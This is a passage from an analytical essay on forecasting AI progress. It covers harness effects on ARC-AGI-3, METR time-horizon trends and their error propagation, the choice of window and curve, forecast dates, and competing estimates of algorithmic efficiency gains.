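A model's score can change even when the test stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context.

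The first score is better for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The second is closer to what Astra can do with software built to suit it. A trend that used the standard harness for earlier models and the other harness for Astra would show an extra rise of 37 percentage points caused by the change of harness rather than by the new model.

The ECI is exposed to this kind of error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that outside sources generally don't test different models with the same set-up, and when a model had several scores on a benchmark, they took the highest. If developers put more effort into their harnesses every year, the index will rise partly for that reason. Someone measuring useful systems may want to include that effect, but it would be drift in a measurement of the models alone.

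### Predicting time horizons from other tests

If the ECI and METR's time horizons both measure general capability, one should predict the other. This offers a calibration of METR's results on different tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The fit was good, with an *R*² of 0.85, and gave

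time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

on their original scale. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale, so its predicted horizon is about three hours, against METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median *R*² was only 0.62. SWE-bench Verified on its own predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

In February 2026, a forum writer tried to predict the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published one. The writer added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, fitted an index to ten agentic or difficult reasoning tests, and related it to METR's horizons for eight recent models. The prediction was far above the 7.9 hours that the writer's Twitter followers expected on average, mostly because of one very high score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The writer suspected that Anthropic had published its most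 flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours instead.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the same benchmarks. Adding this model to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder. As a result, Opus 4.6 fell from well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to slightly behind it, although neither model's benchmark scores had changed.

The reversal happened because the two models had only one test in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The rest of the comparison relied on the estimated difficulty of tests that only one of them had taken. Anyone who makes such a prediction should repeat the fit, leaving out one model or benchmark at a time. This check would have revealed the dependence on ARC-AGI-2 before Gemini's scores did.

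The guess of 8.7 hours fell between METR's standard estimate of 12 hours and the 5 to 8 hours from alternative methods, so the exercise neither confirmed METR's figure nor cast much doubt on it. The exercise was also no longer a clean test of the index, because the writer had overridden the index's prediction.

Growth rates may be easier to compare than individual models' time horizons. Time horizons based on WeirdML, a separate machine-learning benchmark, were nearly four times as long as METR's in early 2026 but doubled at a similar pace, about every five months. In the linking equation, that suggests a large *a* and a *b* close to 1.

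Such agreement is reassuring only if the tests have different errors. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons, by factors of about 1.95 and 1.75. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the same measurement artefact could explain both speedups, because people design benchmarks in response to the models available at the time. Both records also rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade. If models are improving faster on those tasks than on other work, the two records will agree but both will exaggerate general progress.

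## Carrying measurement errors into a growth rate

Errors in individual compute figures and test scores matter to forecasters mainly because they can change the estimated growth rate. Analysts usually estimate that rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute or capability against release date. An error of a given size can change the line's slope a lot or not at all, depending on how many models share it and when they were released.

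### The slope and its standard error

Suppose model *i* came out at time *t*ᵢ, in years, with training compute *C*ᵢ, and let *y*ᵢ = ln *C*ᵢ. If compute grows exponentially, the points scatter around a line *y* = *a* + *bt*. The yearly growth factor is e^*b* and the doubling time is (ln 2)/*b*. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With *t̄* and *ȳ* for the averages, its slope is

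*b* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / *S*, where *S* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Each *y*ᵢ therefore has a weight of (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)/*S*. Models from the middle of the period hardly affect the slope, and models at either end affect it most. If the *y*ᵢ have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the weighted errors add as squares and the standard error of the slope is

SE(*b*) = σ/√*S* ≈ (σ/*T*) × √(12/*n*)

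The approximation is for *n* models spread evenly over *T* years.

If 30 compute estimates are spread evenly over five years, and each has an independent standard uncertainty of a factor of 2 (equivalent to Epoch AI's Confident grade), then σ = ln 2 = 0.69 and the standard error of the yearly log growth rate is 0.69/5 × √0.4 = 0.088. The yearly growth factor is therefore uncertain by only about 9%, so an estimate of 4x a year has a one-standard-error range of 3.7x to 4.4x. Even if all 30 estimates had the Speculative grade, with a standard uncertainty of a factor of 8.2, the growth factor would be uncertain by about 30%.

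Real models also scatter around the line because developers build them in different sizes. Statistical software calculates the standard error from the total scatter, which already includes the independent measurement errors, so an analyst who adds those errors separately counts them twice. The standard error doesn't include errors that the points share.

### Constant bias and drift

If every estimate is double the true value, each *y*ᵢ rises by ln 2 and the slope stays exactly the same.

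Suppose the estimates are right at the start of the five years and three times too high at the end, with the overstatement growing smoothly. This adds (ln 3)/5 = 0.22 to *b*, which multiplies the estimated growth factor by 1.25, so true growth of 4x a year is measured as about 5x. The 95% interval would run from 4.2x to 5.9x and exclude the true value. With 300 models instead of 30, the interval would narrow to between 4.7x and 5.3x, and its lower end would be further from the true value.

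A threefold overstatement is plausible, since assuming the usual utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5 for Reflection's Beam would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6. If a threefold overstatement appeared suddenly halfway through the record, perhaps because most developers changed their model designs at about the same time, the measured growth would be about 5.6x. A sudden change raises the measured growth more than a gradual one because all the later models have the full error.

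METR probably encountered drift when it repeated its time-horizon analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, annotators had sorted the problems by how long they thought an engineer would need, and METR converted "under 15 minutes" into 3.9 minutes. When METR's testers tried four problems with that label, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two attempts at problems labelled "1 to 4 hours" averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 METR assumed.

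If those few attempts are typical, the recorded lengths were about eight times too short for easy problems and roughly right for hard ones. That would make weak models look much weaker than they were and leave strong models nearly unaffected:

| | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Rise between them | 6-fold | 62-fold |
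| Doublings | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The same two models, with the same release dates, therefore give a doubling time less than half as long on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the time labels may not explain the whole gap. The labels never changed, but the measurement error changed over time because models progressed from the badly labelled problems to the well-labelled ones.

### Simulating the whole record

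The formulas above are enough when the errors are simple. With missing values, errors that affect only some models, or a curve instead of a line, it is easier to simulate:

1. List each model's release date, best estimate and error budget. Mark which errors are independent and which are shared, and by which models.
2. Draw each shared error once and apply it to every model it affects. For drift, draw its size at the end of the record and scale it down for earlier models.
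3. Draw each independent error separately for every model.
4. Refit the line and record the growth rate, along with any forecast date that depends on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% interval.
6. For each assumption that nobody can test, change it and run everything again. Report the result as a separate scenario.

It is easy to confuse steps 2 and 3, and doing so makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 30 compute estimates also have a drift that starts at zero and has a standard uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 in either direction by the fifth year. Drawing the drift once per simulation raises the uncertainty in the growth factor from 9% to 13%, but drawing it separately for each model raises it only to 10%, because most of the drift then averages out.

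Step 6 keeps the analyst from having to invent a probability. Suppose the record shows growth of 5x a year and the public evidence can't settle whether utilisation has fallen:

| Assumption about compute estimates | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 5.0x | 4.3x to 5.8x |
| Overstatement rises smoothly to 3x | 4.0x | 3.5x to 4.6x |
| Overstatement jumps to 3x halfway through | 3.6x | 3.1x to 4.2x |

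An average of the three would be about 4.2x, which none of the assumptions predicts.

METR ran a simulation like this in 2025 to forecast when models would reach a time horizon of one month, which it defines as 167 working hours. For each source of error, METR perturbed its data 10,000 times and recalculated the date each time. It varied the tasks, the runs, the models, the weighting of similar tasks and the strength of regularisation, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

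The random factors for task length were independent, so they largely averaged out, but an error shared by all the long tasks would not have. METR also left out future changes in the trend and the question of whether its tasks resemble real work, which it said accounted for most of its uncertainty.

A simulation like this needs repeating as the record grows. In March 2026, METR removed the penalty it had varied in 2025, which it now considered a mistake, after the penalty had begun to inflate the newest models' horizons.

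### Errors in the latest time horizons

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry found two changes that mostly affect recent models. Removing the penalty lowers their time horizons by up to 20%, and using only private tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. The effect on the doubling time depends on the length of the record. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every 89 days doubles 8.2 times. Lowering the last value by 40% removes 0.74 of a doubling (log₂(0.6) = −0.74), which leaves 7.46 doublings in 730 days, or one every 98 days.

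| Record | Original doubling time | Last value 20% lower | 40% lower | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 89 days | 106 days | 139 days | 174 days |
| Two years | 89 days | 93 days | 98 days | 101 days |
| Seven years | 196 days | 201 days | 208 days | 212 days |

These figures use only the first and last values. If a line is fitted to 11 evenly spaced models over two years, lowering only the last value by 40% gives 93 days, compared with 98 from the endpoint calculation. But an error that affects the newest model often affects the few before it as well, so the endpoint calculation doesn't necessarily overstate the effect.

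The last column bears on Tom Cunningham's worry that METR may have misjudged the lengths of its long tasks. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have lengths from timed human attempts. If the estimates for the rest were all double the true lengths, the latest horizons could be up to double their true values too. An error of that size would barely change the seven-year trend, but it could create much of an apparent acceleration within a single year.

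The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* similarly argues that the trend is visible over several years, but that random error in individual horizons hides it over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the two models' intervals overlap substantially. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models attempted the same tasks. Still, the table supports the general point, since an error that hardly matters over seven years can nearly double the estimated doubling time over six months.

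### Choosing the window

The starting date matters much more than any of these corrections does over two years. METR published three doubling times in January 2026 from largely the same data:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9x |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |

Neither of the other two rates falls inside the interval for models since 2023. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of starting date. The three figures also aren't independent, because every model in the 2024 window is in the other two. For the longest window, METR had to combine results from its old and new suites, since it hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new one.

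The January figures predate the removal of the penalty, but the correction seems to have made little difference. On the site Old/New, Poleg uses METR's results file, with data up to April 2026, and reports doubling times of about 188 days over the full record and 129 days since 2023.

A longer window reduces random error in two ways, because it usually includes more models and because its length, *T*, appears outside the square root in the formula for the standard error. If models come out at a steady rate, doubling the window cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. METR lengthened the window in its original study for this reason. Its first analysis covered only 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months, or three months with the 2024 models alone. METR then wrote the very short tasks in its suite to measure models as far back as GPT-2.

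Fitting one growth rate to a long window assumes that the rate never changed. Suppose each time horizon has an independent error of a factor of 1.5. Ten models spread over two years would then give a doubling time of 89 days, with a 95% interval from 77 to 105, and 17 models over seven years would give 196 days, with an interval from 183 to 212. These intervals are too far apart for random error of that size to explain the difference, so either progress sped up or the measurement drifted.

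Choosing a breakpoint after looking at the chart tends to exaggerate the change in slope, because some stretch of a noisy record always looks steep. When METR first noticed the faster pace, it had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and it said it had low confidence in that trend. It recommended a formal test for a change in slope once more data arrived.

For forecasting, the choice of window depends on which causes of growth will last. Developers have been training models with reinforcement learning to carry out long series of actions, which could explain the faster growth since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says such training will more likely than not keep growth above the earlier rate, but that the gain could be a one-off. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share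 of compute spending. The measured horizons can't show which causes will last, so the three rates are best treated as separate scenarios.

Fitting the line only to record-setting models, as is usual for these charts, creates another problem. A model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive, so the records are too high on average. This does not bias the slope if the errors stay the same size, but intervals have been wider for recent models, which suggests that the overstatement may have grown.

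### Are 14 tasks enough?

One critic objected that the most-discussed part of METR's chart rested on very few tasks. The leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four during 2025, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but failed all of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. Those failures lowered its fitted horizon to 59 minutes, and solving one or two more tasks could have raised it considerably.

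The critic also thought the logistic curve made the exponential trend almost inevitable. The critic recovered much the same trend using only each model's overall success rate, a fixed slope and the list of task lengths.

In reply, a METR researcher fitted a straight line to success rates instead of a logistic curve and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. This reader argued that even a 75–150% change in a horizon hardly matters on a logarithmic scale.

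How much an error in the horizon changes the growth rate depends on how many doublings the record contains. A 150% increase multiplies a horizon by 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. The seven-year record contains 13 doublings, so such an error at one end would change the long-run doubling time by about a tenth. One year at the 2024 rate contains only 4.1 doublings, so the same error would change the result by about a third. The reply is therefore right about the long-run trend, but the critic is still right to warn against reading much into 2025 alone.

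The replies also help explain why overall success rates are enough to recover the trend. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each extra percentage point of success multiplies the horizon by a similar factor. Models have gained those points at a steady pace, which was not inevitable, so the trend is a real finding about these tasks. But how exponential it looks depends on how METR spaced them.

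After the replies, the critic accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter, but was still concerned that the tasks match what developers are training for. METR had published short descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could train on similar problems without seeing the originals. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce the noise but wouldn't address this concern.

### Which curve describes the trend?

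A constant doubling time is an assumption. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2 tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, two allowed growth to speed up, and the last levelled off. All four fitted almost equally well, each with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result) of 0.067. But their forecasts were very different, and the horizon on the levelling-off curve almost never reached one month.

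A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis started in 2023, and expected a straight line or a slight upward bend to fit better once older models were included. With the older results added, the Brier scores were about 0.064 and the four curves still fitted almost equally well.

METR fits an exponential because it described the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight-line rise in hours or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve because there has been no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data could greatly change the predicted ceiling. These are good reasons for using the simplest curve that fits, but they aren't evidence that growth will stay exponential. The data are also consistent with a growth rate that gradually rises or falls.

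A gentle bend can change a long forecast completely. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days, and compare three cases:

| Each doubling takes | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 355 days | 850 days |
| The same time | 393 days | 1,310 days |
| 10% more time than the last | 434 days | 2,090 days |

After three doublings, the cases differ by about 10%, which would be hard to detect with errors as large as METR's. After ten doublings, the slowest case has taken about two and a half times as long as the fastest. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 1,310 days, so the time horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years.

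An AI that could do any task a skilled person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by definition. If anyone builds one, the time horizon must therefore at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that there is little data on how this speed-up would go. In a forecasting model published by AI Futures, varying the parameter that controls the speed-up moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

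### From a growth rate to a date

With a constant doubling time *d*, the time needed to go from a horizon of *h* to a target *H* is

*D* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is a reasonable starting point. Reaching a one-month horizon (167 hours) from there takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, which is about 300 days at the 2024 rate, 440 at the 2023 rate and 660 at the long-run rate. If a model reached 16 hours on 1 April 2026, the three forecasts for a one-month horizon would be January 2027, June 2027 and January 2028.

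Counting a month as 720 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours would add 2.1 doublings to the forecast, or six months to more than a year.

A twofold error in the starting value moves the date by exactly one doubling time, which is 89, 131 or 196 days. How much that matters depends on how far away the target is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the one-month target was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would have delayed the date by only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would have delayed it by 4.8 years.

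Only 3.4 doublings remain from a starting value of 16 hours, so the starting value matters relatively more. At the 2023 rate, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time puts the remaining time at 362 to 545 days, or roughly 90 days either side of the middle. A twofold error in the starting value moves the date by 131 days. Forecasters once needed mainly a good estimate of the growth rate, but they now also need good measurements of the latest models, and those measurements are becoming less reliable.

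Adding these two errors in quadrature gives about 160 days, but that assumes they are independent. If the latest model's horizon is overestimated, the starting value is too high and the fitted slope is too steep, and both make the date too early. In the worst case the errors add directly, to about 220 days. A simulation that refits the line and recalculates the date on each run accounts for this correlation.

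Whether progress looks ahead of METR's 2025 forecast depends on the starting value. METR's standard estimate of the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours. If growth from there slowed to the long-run rate, the horizon would still reach one month by about February 2028, a few months before the forecast's 80% interval begins. Starting from the 5 to 8 hours that alternative methods suggest, it would reach one month between June and October 2028, which is inside the interval. METR's simulation did not include the modelling choices behind these different starting values.

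### Intervals for some inputs, scenarios for others

Epoch AI combined the two ways of handling uncertainty in its 2025 forecast of how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It gave probability distributions to three inputs, namely how much computing a dollar of hardware provides, how long the largest training run lasts, and how compute is distributed among models. The 80% intervals on its chart cover only these. For the other three, it wrote scenarios:

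| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP** | **61** | **235** | **528** |

The shaded interval around the median leaves out most of the uncertainty about investment. Epoch AI also varied the inputs one at a time. Hardware efficiency and training time had little effect. The total number of models and the distribution of compute mattered most by 2030, and using the distribution from an unusual year could change the count by up to a factor of 2.

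Epoch AI doesn't say how likely either outer scenario is, so the range from 61 to 528 has no known probability. Each outer scenario sets all three of its inputs to an extreme. That would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent, but an investment boom could easily bring more models and more competitors too.

Epoch AI did check whether the scenarios were physically possible. Early versions needed too much electricity, so it cut the largest investment by a third in the median scenario (from about $300 billion) and by half in the aggressive one (from $2 trillion). Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training in 2030, while projections of power for all AI that year centre on about 100 GW. Epoch AI calls that plausible but unlikely. A check like this can rule out part of a range without assuming anything about the probabilities.

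In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to plan for a range of scenarios instead of a single predicted date. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Such a trigger doesn't depend on choosing the right window or curve, but someone still has to measure whether the event has happened.

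Some decisions don't need a narrower range. A regulator with enough staff to review ten models a year can tell from Epoch AI's forecast that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is likely to cause trouble by 2030, because even the conservative scenario has 61 models above it. But a regulator deciding whether to hire for 60 models or 500 would need to know which investment scenario is coming true, and a better estimate of hardware efficiency wouldn't help much.

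## Separating better algorithms from more compute

Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because developers use that compute better. If a shortage of chips or money slowed the growth of compute, a forecaster would need to know how much progress would continue anyway. Researchers call better use of compute a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it takes less training compute to reach a given capability. The name is slightly misleading, because some of the gain comes from better data.

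To measure the gain, an analyst asks how much compute would have had to grow to produce a year's rise in capability with unchanged methods, then divides by how much compute actually grew:

yearly efficiency gain = growth in equivalent compute / growth in actual compute

Suppose capability rises as if compute grew 30-fold a year.

| Actual growth in compute | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| 5x a year | 6x a year |
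| 4x a year | 7.5x a year |
| 2.5x a year | 12x a year |

Underestimating compute growth inflates the estimated efficiency gain by the same factor. In the earlier example, a developer's total compute grew fivefold a year, but counting only pre-training gave fourfold growth. That mistake would raise the estimated efficiency gain from 6x to 7.5x, because the effect of the uncounted compute would be attributed to better algorithms. Overestimating the compute of recent models has the reverse effect. An error that scales every compute figure by the same factor cancels out.

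### Why the split is hard to identify

The 30x is harder to estimate than the growth in compute, because it depends on how much capability extra compute buys. A simple model is

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If ln *F* rises by *g* each year and *b* by Δ*b*, capability rises by *kg* + Δ*b*, and the efficiency gain is e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

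A steady trend reveals only the sum, *kg* + Δ*b*. Leading models gain 0.55 units a year on the original scale of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines dozens of tests. If compute grows 4.5x a year, *g* is 1.5. Δ*b* must then be 0.4 if *k* is 0.1, which means efficiency improves 55-fold a year, whereas if *k* is 0.3, Δ*b* is only 0.1 and efficiency improves 1.4-fold. Both fit the trend perfectly, and more years of the same trend wouldn't help to choose between them.

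Models with unusual amounts of compute for their release date can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, and *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that more such models would substantially help this analysis. But few exist, and developers didn't choose their compute at random, so each study adds its own assumption. Costa's audit found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The main studies therefore measure capability in other ways.

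### The estimate of 3x a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and fitted a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*_eff^α + *B* / *D*_eff^β

Here *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. *N*_eff and *D*_eff are the number of parameters and the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 therefore has a larger *N*_eff than a model from 2015 with the same number of parameters.

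The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), usually rounded to 3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data.

Extending the trend over nine years gives a total gain of about 22,000x from better algorithms, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. But the 22,000x figure is an extrapolation, because no comparison in the dataset showed a gain of even 10,000x.

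The study assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that differences in efficiency can bias the estimates, because developers can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit overestimates the contribution of data and underestimates that of efficiency. If they use less, perhaps because they are already ahead, the bias reverses.

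Whitfill simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

Whitfill also noticed that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, against 0.04 in the 2024 study. If selection bias explained the whole difference, the study's estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high, and the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. He called this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the error. Ho and colleagues left out *E* in most of their fits, which by itself lowers β, and they found that including it hardly changed the halving time.

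### The estimate of 6x a year

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated *k* separately from the overall trend. Meta trained several sizes of each LLaMA model with the same methods and data, so the differences within a family should come from compute alone. Three families of four models gave an average *k* of 0.168. At that slope, tenfold more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

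Applying this slope to leading models, and leaving out distilled ones, they found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The range across the families runs from 1x to 50x, in large part because *k* is uncertain. Two growth rates, 0.55 units of capability and 4.5x of compute, are enough to roughly reproduce the results:

| Family used for *k* | *k* | Growth in equivalent compute | Divided by 4.5 | Published estimate (95% interval) |
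|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21x | 4.7x | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3.5x | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 22x | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The choice of model family changes the estimate by up to a factor of six, compared with a quarter for raising the growth in compute from 4x to 5x. Even with *k* fixed, the published intervals are wide because the growth of *b* is also uncertain. Better records of individual closed training runs could narrow the interval for each family, but they wouldn't show which slope is right. Ho and colleagues distrusted the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

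The main weakness is the assumption that Meta's slope also holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can't check this without similar families of closed models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes and with known compute. Meta's compute figures are unlikely to be as much of a problem, because an error shared by a whole family doesn't change its slope.

Ho and colleagues also tried fitting *k* to every model with a compute estimate. When they fitted a line to capability against compute, ignoring dates, they got gains of 2.7x to 3.5x a year. Those figures are probably too low, because this method attributes improvements from better algorithms to compute. When they fitted date and compute together, the gain rose to 20x a year (95% interval 7x to 40x). Such a large change would be expected if compute and date rise together.

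### Looking for cheaper models that match earlier ones

A more direct method is to pick a level of capability, find the first model to reach it, and track how little compute later models need to reach the same level. This doesn't require estimating a slope.

Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their main result. They sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line through the models in each band that set new records for low compute. In ten bands, the compute needed fell by between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The bands overlap, so these aren't ten independent results. The bands are also wide: with *k* at 0.168, the capability gap between the bottom and top of a band equals the gain from using six times as much compute. A less capable model that used less compute can therefore be mistaken for a more efficient one.

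Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 shows how badly the method can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year. Ho and colleagues used the example as a warning, since nobody thinks algorithms improved that fast. The two developers could have differed in efficiency all along.

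The compute figures are also doubtful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives no source for either one, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's compute. If both were outside estimates with the standard uncertainty of Epoch AI's Speculative grade, a factor of 8.2, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 20, and it would be unclear which model had used more compute.

Many other inputs to this check are also outsiders' estimates, particularly the compute of closed models. The check has to exclude any estimates that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. The capability scores come from a statistical fit. Release dates are the only input that outsiders usually know exactly.

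### The estimate of 16x to 60x a year

Aaron Scher used a similar method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several index scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had.

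The median gain was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the scores he considered most informative was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Individual results ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. The largest came from a score that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less estimated compute.

One reader objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two unusually inefficient models. Scher removed them and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the reader accepted that the objection was wrong.

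Errors in the compute estimates are a bigger worry, because the method always selects the lowest estimate. If ten models used the same compute, and each estimate had an independent standard uncertainty of a factor of 2, as for Epoch's Confident grade, the lowest estimate would typically be about a third of the true value. With the Likely grade, it would be about a ninth. As more models reach a score, the lowest estimate will keep falling even if efficiency never improves. Scher saw a version of this problem. His method gave about 200x a year before he corrected what he believed were errors in Epoch's entries for a few models.

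Extremely fast rates also appear in older work on image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute required to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute required to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Changing only the accuracy threshold therefore raised the estimated gain from about 3x a year to more than 200,000x.

Scher checked his result on two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40x reduction per year. But the newer model costs about as much per token and uses many more tokens because it reasons at length before answering. Its higher running cost therefore offsets part of the saving in training.

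### How much do the estimates disagree?

| Estimate | What it measures | Main assumption | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 | All developers are equally efficient at a given date | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Benchmark capability of leading models | Meta's slope holds for everyone | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | Compute to match earlier models | Models in one band are equally capable | 10x (2x to 400x) |
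| Scher, 2025 | Compute to match earlier models | The lowest compute estimates are accurate | 16x to 60x |

Unlike the first two figures, Scher's measures what he calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve if compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because later developers can train on a leading model's outputs. Scher therefore kept distilled models in his data, while the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left them out. His choice makes more sense for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model.

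The two estimates of catch-up are fairly close, with medians of 10x and 16x and wide ranges around both. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the method. Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix because the data were sparse, and Scher replied that their preferred method depends on even less data, just 12 LLaMA models. Both criticisms are fair, and neither method gives a reliable single figure.

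Both sets of benchmark results could also overstate progress if newer models are better prepared for the tests. The compute data mostly cover pre-training, so heavy use of reinforcement learning can also look like greater efficiency. Scher's best guess for catch-up is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Anson Ho, who led both studies under his name, guesses 10x a year for overall progress, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Across Ho's interval, the time it takes for the compute needed for a given capability to halve ranges from about two months to a year. This range is too wide for most forecasts, but it is evidence against no progress.

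### Training experiments

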